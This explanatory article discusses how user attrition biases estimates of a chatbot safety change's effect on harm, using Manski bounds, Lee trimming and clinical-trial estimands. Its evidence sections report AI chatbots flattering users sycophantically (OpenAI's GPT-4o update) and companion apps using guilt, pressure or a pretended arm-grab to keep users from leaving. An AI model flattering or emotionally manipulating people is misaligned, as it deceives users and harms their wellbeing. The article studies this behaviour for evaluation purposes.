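# Bounding the long-run harm rate when a chatbot safety change alters who keeps using it: Manski bounds and Lee trimming

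## What goes wrong when a safety change makes people leave the test?

Manski bounds and Lee trimming, named after the economists Charles Manski and David Lee, are statistical methods for estimating a treatment's effect when some people's outcomes are missing and the treatment may have affected whose outcomes are missing. Both give a range of possible effects rather than a single figure. This missing-data problem arises when a company makes a chatbot safer, some users dislike the result and leave, and the company then measures harm among the users who remain. As of December 2026, no published chatbot experiment appears to have applied either method to a safety change. The real examples come from neighbouring fields, and any chatbot numbers have to be invented for illustration.

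### Random assignment

Companies usually try out a change in an A/B test. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest form, as Microsoft runs it. The company randomly assigns each user to either the existing system or the same system with one new feature. Users of the existing system form the control arm, and the others form the treated arm. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists Airbnb, Amazon, Netflix and Uber among the firms that have invested heavily in these experiments.

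Random assignment matters because it doesn't depend on who the user is. If 1% of a chatbot's users are in crisis, about 1% of each arm will be too, and with a million people per arm the two shares will hardly differ. The same holds for unrecorded traits. So if harm differs between the two whole arms by more than chance would produce, the safety change caused the difference.

That guarantee covers everyone the company assigned, but not the smaller group still using the chatbot three months later, and the company can observe harm in conversations only while users are still having them. A user who is still on the system when the company measures harm is a stayer. When the arms differ in who leaves, or in how many leave, the test has differential attrition. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, met the same difficulty in a randomised study of Job Corps, an American job-training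 programme. Researchers can see a wage only for someone who has a job, and the training changed who had a job. The two groups were comparable when they were randomly assigned, but the employed members of each group were not necessarily comparable. Longer tests make the problem worse because people have more time to leave, and Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, include survivorship bias among the hazards of long-running tests.

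### A change that protects nobody

In this invented example, the safety change has no true effect on harm. Each arm has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 (1%) are high-risk. Each week, 15% of the high-risk users come to harm, and the other 990,000 users face no risk. Nobody leaves the control arm, so 1,500 of its users come to harm each week, a weekly harm rate of 0.15%.

The change protects nobody. It only annoys people, and it annoys the high-risk users most, perhaps because the new refusals fall mainly on the conversations they want to have. In the treated arm 40% of the high-risk users leave, and so do 2% of the others. That leaves 6,000 high-risk users and 970,200 others, and the harm rate among stayers is

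0.15 × 6,000 / (6,000 + 970,200) = 900 / 976,200 ≈ 0.092%.

The rate has dropped by 39%, but the 600 people missing from the count are no better off. They are among the 4,000 high-risk users who left, and the company cannot see the harm they suffer.

A routine analysis would not reveal the problem. The drop is nearly twelve times its standard error (a measure of how far chance moves an estimate), so it would easily pass any significance test. Microsoft's teams also check whether the ratio of users in the two arms matches the one they expected, since a mismatch points to biased selection. Here the company assigned exactly a million users to each arm, so that check finds nothing wrong. Only a second check, on the users who stayed, would find the imbalance, with 1,000,000 in one arm and 976,200 in the other.

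Dmitriev and colleagues describe such a shift in a test of a new ranking algorithm on the search engine Bing. Analysts split users by whether they had seen a "deeplink", an extra link beneath a search result. Sessions per user rose significantly in both groups but did not change significantly across all users. The algorithm had moved some people from the group that saw a deeplink to the group that did not. These people were less active than the average of the group they left and more active than the average of the group they joined, so both averages rose without any change in behaviour.

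*Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback and contributions to online public goods, shows the shift in a trait recorded before treatment. The researchers lost 32.8% of the control sample and 28.5% of the double-treatment sample, largely because people deleted questions before the follow-up. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear. Among the questions that remained, 20.7% in the control group already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in the double-treatment group.

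The published experiment closest to a chatbot safety test was run on social media. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform resembling TikTok, 2 million of whom got randomly picked posts instead of a personalised feed. Views of toxic posts fell by 27% over a month. The abstract attributes this mainly to lighter use by the people most interested in such posts. Few users left the platform entirely, 3.0% in the control arm and 0.6 percentage points more in the treated arm. Kalra's main estimates record a zero for everyone who left, which is accurate for that platform. But the users with the most toxic feeds reported spending more time on other apps, and the zero leaves out whatever they saw there.

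Kalra also bounded the effects with Lee's method and calls the bounds tight, but some of them are implausible. For the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds, the lower bound is a fall of 248 toxic posts viewed a month, though control users in that fifth viewed only 38 on average. Views cannot fall below zero, and so few people left that no assumption about who they were could produce a fall that large. The calculation probably contains an error.

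### The four groups

To state the fault exactly, let D = 1 for a user in the treated arm and D = 0 for a user in the control arm. S(1) is 1 if the user would still be on the system at the time of measurement under the changed version, and 0 if not. S(0) is the same indicator for the current version. Y(1) is 1 if the user would come to harm under the changed version, and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same indicator for the current version. Whether to count harm only on the tested system or harm anywhere is a separate choice. The effect of the change on one user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the effect on a group is the average of that difference over its members.

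Every user has a value for both versions, but the test reveals only the values for the arm the user is in, and it reveals harm only if the user stays. In the invented case, Y(1) equals Y(0) for every user, so the 39% drop came entirely from S.

Since S(0) and S(1) can each be 0 or 1, there are four kinds of user.

| Group | S(0) | S(1) | Among control stayers? | Among treated stayers? | Users per million in the invented case |
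|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-stayers | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 976,200 |
| Driven away | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | 23,800 |
| Kept | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Never-stayers | 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 |

Always-stayers are therefore the only group found among the stayers in both arms. The control stayers also include people the change would have driven away, and the treated stayers also include people the change has kept. In the invented case, always-stayers have a harm rate of 0.092% in both arms, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. The overall rate for control stayers is higher because they also include 23,800 people whose harm rate is about 2.5%.

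Comparing always-stayers in the two groups would solve the problem, but the company can't tell which users they are. A control user who is still chatting in the third month may be an always-stayer or may be someone the change would have driven away, and nobody can observe what that person would have done with the other version.

Medical statisticians use the same four groups, which *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* calls always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors, because the missing people have died. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an artificial example of how large the error can be. A drug raises quality of life from 700 to 900 points for the 20% of patients who would survive with or without it. It also saves another 40%, who live on in poor health at 600 points, and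 kills a further 20%, who would have scored 800 without it. Treated survivors are one-third always-survivors and two-thirds rescued patients, and they average 700. Control survivors are half always-survivors and half patients whom the drug would have killed, and they average 750. An analyst comparing survivors would conclude that the drug lowers quality of life by 50 points, although it adds 200 points for the always-survivors, the only patients who have a quality of life under both treatments.

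So a shift in who remains can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. A chatbot change that helps every user could look harmful if it kept many vulnerable people who would otherwise have left. The parallel with medicine fails in one respect, because Rubin treats a dead patient's quality of life as undefined, whereas someone who has quit a chatbot can still come to harm.

### A range in place of a number

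The invented case started with a known answer, but a company has only its own data. The running example, also invented, shows what such data might look like. When the company measures harm, 80% of control users and 78% of treated users are still on the system. Harm occurs in 0.15% of control stayers and 0.06% of treated stayers. Per million users assigned to each arm, that is 1,200 harmed among 800,000 control stayers and 468 among 780,000 treated stayers. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the change cut the harm rate among stayers by 60%, or 0.09 percentage points.

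Before asking about harm, it helps to ask something simpler: how many users are always-stayers? Random assignment makes the four groups equally large in both arms, apart from chance. So always-stayers plus driven away make 80%, and always-stayers plus kept make 78%. That is two equations for three unknowns. The change may have driven away 2% of users and kept none, or driven away 12% and kept 10%. At the limit it drove away 22% and kept 20%, because only 22% of treated users and 20% of control users are gone. The share of always-stayers lies somewhere between 58% and 78%, and the data cannot narrow it further. (Lee trimming settles on 78% by assuming that the change moves people in one direction only.)

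This is a small example of partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, defines a quantity as partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set, and its ends are the bounds. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the set as containing every value that could have generated the observed data under the assumptions made.

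A larger sample would make the estimates of 80% and 78% more precise, but the range for always-stayers would still run from 58% to 78%. Manski therefore distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which do not. The problem remains here because each new batch of users includes leavers whose outcomes are unseen. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* adds that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. If the company in the first case had run its test on 100 million users per arm, it would still have found the same wrong answer, a 39% drop, but with a standard error one tenth as large.

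The company can still get a single number if it makes strong enough assumptions. The usual one is that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that leaving is unrelated to harm. Anyone who compares the users who stayed and reads the difference as the effect of the change is assuming something similar. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible in experiments that lose track of their subjects, and it is false in the first invented case, where high-risk users leave at twenty times the rate of everyone else. Under what he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

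An old objection to honest ranges is that they tend to be too wide to use. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a conservative treatment of missing survey answers, but by 1977 he was playing it down because the error figures it gave were too large to be useful. Many researchers still feel that way about bounds. Dmitriev and colleagues go further and advise ignoring a segment's figures if the share of users in it differs significantly between the arms. Applied to stayers, this would throw out the long-run harm data in any large test where the change affects how many people stay, and those are the data a safety team most needs. Bounds keep the data but give a range instead of a single number. How much that matters depends on the question. Molinari points out that even a loose region may be enough to show whether a policy has a nonnegative effect. A company deciding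 whether to keep a safety change often has a similar question, and if every value in the range for the change's effect on harm is below zero, the change reduced harm.

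## Do people use a chatbot more or less once it is made safer?

In the running example, the safety change causes some users to leave. Most of the available evidence also suggests that making a chatbot safer reduces use. People say they would return to chatbots that flatter them, and in one company's test they did, so removing the flattery should reduce use. But some manipulative behaviours put people off, and removing those might keep users who would otherwise quit. The evidence is mostly indirect, because no company appears to have published a randomised test of a chatbot safety change that reports how many users stayed in each arm.

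### GPT-4o and GPT-5

The best-known case began with a change that made a chatbot less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the company narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations, then gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

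Four employees told the newspaper about that result, but the article gives no figures. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives no return rates either. It reports that the company's small A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and that the people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

HH was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and praised users too much. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH before the launch and thought something was off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released HH because users in the A/B test had responded well.

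The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the March version, GG, on Monday. GG was a poor baseline for safety, since the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

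The complaints are consistent with the A/B test, because a change can raise the average rate of return while annoying a minority, who may be the people who post about it. HH was the default for only a few days, so the test doesn't show whether users would have stayed for months. It's also risky to conclude that removing flattery would lose as many users as adding it gained, because people who have grown attached to a chatbot may react more strongly to losing it than newcomers would to never having had it.

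GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, is closer to a real safety change. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, recounts that users protested and Altman restored it for paying customers within days.

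In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries again rely on four employees for this account. Turley's claim about the safer version is an executive's judgement, and neither the announcement as reported nor the article compares GPT-5 with a control arm. Turley also wrote that the company was facing its worst competitive pressure ever, which could slow growth whatever users thought of GPT-5.

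OpenAI then said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and that 0.1% of users still chose the model every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but it would be 800,000 if OpenAI meant 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that the New York Times reported. Some of them objected to the newer models' guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. The 0.1% figure leaves out people who missed GPT-4o but didn't pay for it, and people who had already quit.

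The groups a safety team worries about are about as small as that 0.1%. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Nobody has published how much these groups overlap with the people who wanted GPT-4o back. If the overlap is large, a company could record much less harm after losing a tiny share of its users.

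### What randomised experiments show

Researchers outside the companies have tested sycophancy with random assignment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives over eight turns, half with a chatbot that took their side and half with one that did not. On average, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher than the other group did.

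These ratings measure intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants came back. The experiment probably also overstates what a company would lose by toning down flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, say they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A company would normally aim for a balanced chatbot, but the experiments had no neutral version for comparison.

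Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide evidence in both directions. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving with guilt, pressure or a teaser. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

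The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, each of whom chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen response. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a polite farewell and 3.60 after a teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). All the manipulative replies increased the number of messages, including one in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm.

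A goodbye that keeps someone chatting longer may also make them more likely to quit the app. In a separate randomised experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated their intention to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 74 after the arm-grabbing. The teaser scored 43, which was not reliably different from the neutral farewell. So a company that removed needy or coercive goodbyes would probably see shorter sessions, but it might keep more of its users over time. Removing teasers would also shorten sessions, with no sign that it would keep more users. The ratings are weak evidence of what people would do, since they concern a fictional app and a single exchange.

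The best figures on user retention come from Chai, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a change meant to increase engagement and does not measure safety. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a second model chose which one to send. Chai built three versions of this second model. One favoured replies likely to keep the user talking, another favoured replies the user was unlikely to ask the chatbot to rewrite, and the third combined both aims. In an A/B test, Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users, gave another group no second model, and counted how many users in each group came back over 30 days.

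| What the second model favoured | Change in average chat length | Change in 30-day retention | Extra stayers as a share of that group's stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that keep the user talking | +23.6% | +12.1% | 10.8% |
| Replies the user won't want rewritten | +3.6% | +24.7% | 19.8% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | 23.3% |

The version that lengthened chats most raised retention least. A safety team that sees conversations get shorter therefore can't assume that people are leaving.

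The last column is calculated from the retention figures. If one group retains 30.3% more people than the other, the extra people make up 0.303 / 1.303, or about 23%, of its stayers. In the running example, the share is (80 − 78) / 80, or 2.5%. On Chai, changing only which of four drafts the user saw produced a share about nine times as large. Those users were new to an entertainment app, so an established assistant may well see smaller shifts, but 2.5% is not an extreme assumption.

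*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another paper on Chai's chatbots, partly avoids the problem of measuring only the users who stay. It divides the number of users active at a given moment by the number in the original group. Like Kalra's zeros for people who left, this is accurate for use of the app but not for harm that could occur anywhere, including off the app.

Social media companies have faced a similar trade-off, as the small loss of users in Kalra's experiment suggests. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen people for six weeks, and those people spent less time on the sites. In 2020, Facebook tested demoting posts that a model predicted users would call "bad for the world". The New York Times reported that November that the test made people open Facebook less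 often. Facebook then tried a weaker version that left more of the bad posts in place, and it did not reduce use. The size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots, because these experiments changed which posts by other people a user saw, whereas a chatbot safety change alters the replies the user receives.

### Removing a feature people came for

A safety change can also remove the main reason some people use a chatbot. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including subscribers who had paid for it. Characters that had taken part in the role-play now replied "let's change the subject".

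De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so a seasonal swing is an unlikely explanation.

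Replika made the change for everyone, so there was no randomised control group, and the Reddit posts measure users' mood rather than how much they used the app. Some people may have quit without posting, and others may have posted angrily every day and kept paying. In late March the company offered the old version back to people who had joined before 1 February. The offer suggests it took the reaction seriously, but doesn't show how many users it had lost.

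Character.AI, another companion app, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by late November, and it limited their daily use in the meantime. If the company had first tried this on a random half of its teenagers, almost none in the treated arm would have remained in open-ended chat. Recorded harm in that arm would have fallen to nearly zero even if every teenager in it had moved to a more dangerous app.

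### Changes that most users never notice

Some safety changes affect only a few conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. A user might hint at suicide on Monday, then on Thursday ask a question that looks harmless by itself. In the company's tests on simulated high-risk cases, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

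OpenAI also checked everyday chats and found "no meaningful user preference" between responses with and without the summaries. It doesn't say how many people took part or whether it assigned them at random, and it reports no retention data. The result is encouraging for ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about people in distress, whose conversations the summaries are meant to change.

A hypothetical calculation shows why that gap matters. In the running example's control arm, a million users are assigned, 800,000 stay and 1,200 of those stayers are harmed. Suppose all the harm occurs among 2,000 high-risk stayers, and a safety change protects nobody but leads a quarter of those 2,000 to leave, while nobody else reacts. The share of users who stay falls by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than one standard error in a test of this size, so the company would probably see no effect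 on retention. Yet recorded harm falls from 1,200 people to about 900, which lowers the harm rate by about a quarter even though the change protected nobody.

### Heavy use and poor outcomes

A company might hope that any lost use is good for users. A four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI seems to support this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation topic. Among the 981 people in the final sample, those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The differences were small. One standard deviation of extra daily use went with 0.03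 points more loneliness on a 1-to-4 scale and 0.10 points more dependence on a 1-to-5 scale.

The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided for themselves how long to chat beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, but that can't account for a break-up that happened later. Growing loneliness might also cause heavier use rather than result from it. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show how they would have fared over the month without one.

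The trial also has an attrition problem, since its final sample includes only 39% of the 2,539 people it enrolled. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or used the wrong mode. All three criteria depend on what people did after they were assigned a chatbot, and the type of chatbot may have influenced that behavior. Even the comparison between text and voice is therefore limited to people who stayed in the sample.

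The link between heavy use and poor outcomes is useful for analysing a safety test even if it isn't causal. It suggests that harm is unevenly spread across levels of use, so a change that makes the heaviest users leave probably removes an unusually lonely and dependent group from the data. That is a reason to doubt that leaving is unrelated to harm. This trial can't show whether leaving makes those people better off, because that is a causal question.

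### One change, opposite responses

Lee's method requires that a safety change not make some users stay and others leave. Several of these cases make that doubtful. Users in OpenAI's A/B test came back to HH more often, while vocal critics found its flattery absurd. Some people like those critics might use a plainer chatbot more, while others might leave because it seems cold. In the farewell experiment, people also reacted to the same message in opposite ways. When the chatbot pretended to grab their arm, some called it a weirdo and others politely offered to come back later.

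OpenAI eventually responded by letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", which suggests that they don't all want the same tone.

Cheng and colleagues, however, looked for traits that altered the appeal of sycophancy, including personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and found none that reliably did, so the preference for being agreed with may be fairly general. But their test could detect only differences between groups defined by the traits they measured. If one agreeable person in ten disliked flattery and the other nine liked it, agreeable people as a group would still appear to like it.

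No experiment can show how the change affected each user's decision to stay, but a company could provide better evidence by reporting retention separately for people who had praised the old version's warmth and people who had complained about it. If the safer version kept fewer users in one group and more in the other, the change would be driving some users away while persuading others to stay, and Lee's bounds for the whole test could be wrong. None of the companies discussed here has published such a breakdown.

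## Which long-run harm rate should the test measure?

"The long-run harm rate" could mean at least five different quantities. They are all equal if nobody leaves and nobody comes to harm elsewhere. Once a change affects who stays, they can differ widely, and a test can measure only some of them directly.

Drug regulators face the same problem when patients stop taking a drug or die. They call the quantity a trial sets out to estimate its estimand. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the body through which regulators agree on common rules, lists five strategies for handling events after treatment starts that change what a later measurement means, or whether it exists. For a chatbot, the equivalent event is a user leaving. Under the guideline, researchers should choose the estimand first and then plan data collection around it.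 A company that takes its harm rate from a dashboard of active users is letting the data it already has determine the estimand.

In the table, S and Y mean the same as before, except that Y now covers only harm on the tested system. Each effect is the value under the changed version minus the value under the current one.

| Quantity | What the company averages | Does random assignment identify it? | ICH strategy |
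|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per assigned user | S × Y over everyone assigned | Yes | While on treatment |
| Harm per active user | The average of S × Y divided by the average of S | Yes, but it is not an effect on a fixed group of people | While on treatment |
| Effect on always-stayers | Y(1) − Y(0) over users with S(0) = S(1) = 1 | No | Principal stratum |
| Harm had nobody left | On-system harm over everyone assigned, if all had stayed | No | Hypothetical |
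| Harm anywhere | Harm on any system or none, over everyone assigned | Only if the company follows up everyone | Treatment policy |

ICH's other strategy, the composite, counts the event itself as part of the outcome. A company could count a user as a failure if the user either came to harm or left. In the running example, that gives 201,200 failures per million control users and 220,468 per million treated users. A change that seemed to cut harm by 60% now looks worse than no change, because departures outnumber harms by more than a hundred to one and largely determine the result.

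### Harm per assigned user

For this measure, the company divides the number of users it saw come to harm in each arm by the number it assigned to that arm. Anyone who has left scores zero. In the running example, the control arm has 1,200 harmed users per million and the treated arm has 468, a fall of 732 with a margin of error of about 80. The company doesn't need bounds, because every assigned user has a score and random assignment made the whole arms comparable. But it must recognise people who come back under a new account.

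In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) call this kind of comparison a total effect. It includes every way a treatment can alter the count, including by removing people from risk of being counted. They discuss deaths from prostate cancer among men who may die of heart disease first. A drug that caused enough fatal heart attacks would reduce the number of prostate cancer deaths, because the men it killed could no longer die of prostate cancer.

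The four groups show where the same thing happens in a chatbot test. The effect on harm per assigned user equals

If users who leave count as having zero harm, the safety change alters the average harm rate across all users in the test by (share of always-stayers × effect on always-stayers) − (share driven away × their harm rate under the current version) + (share kept × their harm rate under the changed version).

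Only the first term concerns people who would use the chatbot either way, and it is zero in the earlier case of a change that protects nobody. The second term covers 23,800 people per million with a harm rate of about 2.5%, so the company records 600 fewer harmed users. That count would fall by the same amount whether the change protected those people or sent them to a rival, even a more dangerous one. The third term counts against a change that keeps vulnerable people on the system, however well it treats them.

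The usual advice is to report the number of users who left alongside the number harmed. *Causal inference for the expected number of recurrent events* (2023) points out that an expected count can be small because events are rare or because people drop out early, and so includes survival in the quantity to estimate. A company following that advice would report 732 fewer harmed users per million and 20,000 more departures. Readers could then see that the departures might explain some of the fall in harm, but not how much.

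### Harm per active user

Dividing harm by the number of users who remain only partly corrects for a change looking better because it drove people away. If a change made a random tenth of users leave and did nothing else, harm per assigned user would fall by a tenth and harm per active user would not change. But the users who leave are rarely a random sample. The change that protected nobody cut harm per active user by 39% because high-risk users left faster than the rest.

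Analysts of online experiments know this weakness from commercial measures. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) describes a bad treatment that raises revenue per user because mainly the most active users are left. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) warns that a ratio can fall even when both of its parts have improved, as likes per video play does when plays rise faster than likes. Similarly, harm per conversation would drop if a change led people to ask for more recipes, even with no fewer harmful conversations.

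Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, simulated a streaming service that places an advert between streams. Clicks per active user rose at first, and the estimated long-run effect was close to zero (0.02). After the researchers accounted for users who quit, the expected change in clicks over a user's remaining time on the service was −0.70. They total clicks over everyone, which works because a person who has quit produces no clicks. Totalling harm in the same way would bring us back to harm per assigned user, and losing users would then count in favour of the safety change, whereas it counts against the advert.

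Over a longer test, a company might divide harmful events by user-weeks. The medical counterpart is an event rate while alive. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (Fang, Zhao and Li, 2026) defines this as the expected number of events up to a chosen date divided by the expected time alive up to that date. Without the division, a drug that kept heart patients alive would look worse, because survivors have more time to return to hospital.

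Statisticians disagree about how far such a rate can be interpreted causally. Fang, Zhao and Li stress that its numerator and denominator are each causal quantities for the whole trial population. Young and colleagues discuss a related quantity, the hazard, which is the risk at a given moment among people still at risk. They argue that a difference in hazards generally can't be interpreted as a causal effect, even when a trial can measure it exactly, because the treatment affected who was still at risk. Both positions are reasonable. If harm per active user differs between the arms by more than chance, the safety change caused the difference, but it may have done so by changing who stayed active, without altering anyone's risk.

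The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures* (2020) shows how misleading that can be. In a simulation of heart-failure trials, a drug cut every patient's hospital admission rate by 30%, a true rate ratio of 0.7. The researchers then varied the drug's effect on cardiovascular death.

| Effect of the drug on the risk of cardiovascular death | Ratio of admissions per year alive |
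|---|---|
| Lowers it by 20% | 0.783 |
| None | 0.722 |
| Raises it by 25% | 0.688 |

The more lethal the drug was, the more it appeared to reduce admissions, because the patients with the most admissions also tended to die sooner. The agency did not accept this rate as a suitable target and wanted the effect on death assessed first. A safety team could likewise examine which users left before measuring harm among those who stayed.

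The agency preferred a rate that gives each patient equal weight. Researchers average each patient's events per year, so someone who dies early counts as much as someone who lives. In the simulation, this gave values close to 0.7 whatever the drug did to survival. A chatbot company could similarly average each user's harms per week, including users who quit, for the weeks before they left. That would largely correct for changes in who keeps using the chatbot if each person's risk stayed steady. It would be very noisy for rare harms, though, because a user who was harmed in the first week and then quit would score 1, while one who was harmed once in twelve weeks would score 1/12.

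A rate per user-week can mislead even when the users who leave are no riskier than those who stay. Suppose every user's risk is 1 in 10,000 a week for four weeks and 3 in 10,000 a week for the next four, perhaps because longer histories make the chatbot less reliable. Everyone in the control arm stays for all eight weeks, but a random half of the treated users leave after the fourth. For every 10,000 users assigned to each arm, the control arm has 16 harms in 80,000 user-weeks, or 2 per 10,000, and the treated arm has 10 in 60,000, or about 1.7 per 10,000. The treated arm's rate is 17% lower, although active users in both arms face the same risk each week.

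Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in a simulated trial in *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events*. Patients started with two events a year, and the rate rose by about 65% every 1.2 years. A treatment that halved the risk of death and had no effect on events still produced clearly different event rates while alive, because more treated patients lived into the riskier years.

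### OpenAI's figures

The best-known published numbers on vulnerable chatbot users are also shares of those still active. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had not changed by then, they would amount to at least 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week, respectively.

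Those percentages measure signs of distress among users, not harm the chatbot caused. A person can already be suicidal when they open ChatGPT and get good help from it. The percentages would also fall if people in crisis stopped using ChatGPT, and rise if they came to trust it more.

OpenAI's other headline figure describes the model. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 made responses that fell short of its guidelines less common than under the 15 August version, by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and in those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These estimates come from real traffic, so they cover only conversations that people still chose to have. OpenAI describes no randomised comparison. If the users with the hardest conversations had left between August and October, the rate would have fallen somewhat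 even without the update.

Departures probably don't explain most of the improvement, because OpenAI also tested old and new models on fixed sets of difficult conversations, where departures can't affect the results. On the suicide and self-harm set, automated graders found 91% of the new model's responses acceptable, against 77% for the previous GPT-5. For psychosis and mania, the figures were 92% and 27%. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. The new model is very likely better at answering these conversations. But OpenAI chose them for their difficulty, so the results don't give a rate for ordinary use, and none of these figures measures how many people came to less harm.

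### Missing outcomes and outcomes that don't exist

A value can be missing because nobody recorded it or because it doesn't exist. Lee's Job Corps data had both kinds of gap. Some people missed an interview, and more persistent interviewers could have found out what they earned. Others gave full answers but had no job, so they had no hourly wage to report. Lee set the first problem aside by using only the 9,145 of 15,386 people who had complete records, and developed the trimming method for the second.

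Most evaluations of training programmes avoid the problem of missing wages by studying total earnings, which are accurately counted as zero for anyone out of work. Four years after assignment, the Job Corps group earned about $27 a week more than the control group, whose average was about $200. But total earnings can rise because wages rise or because more people work, just as harm per assigned user can fall because the chatbot is safer or because fewer people use it.

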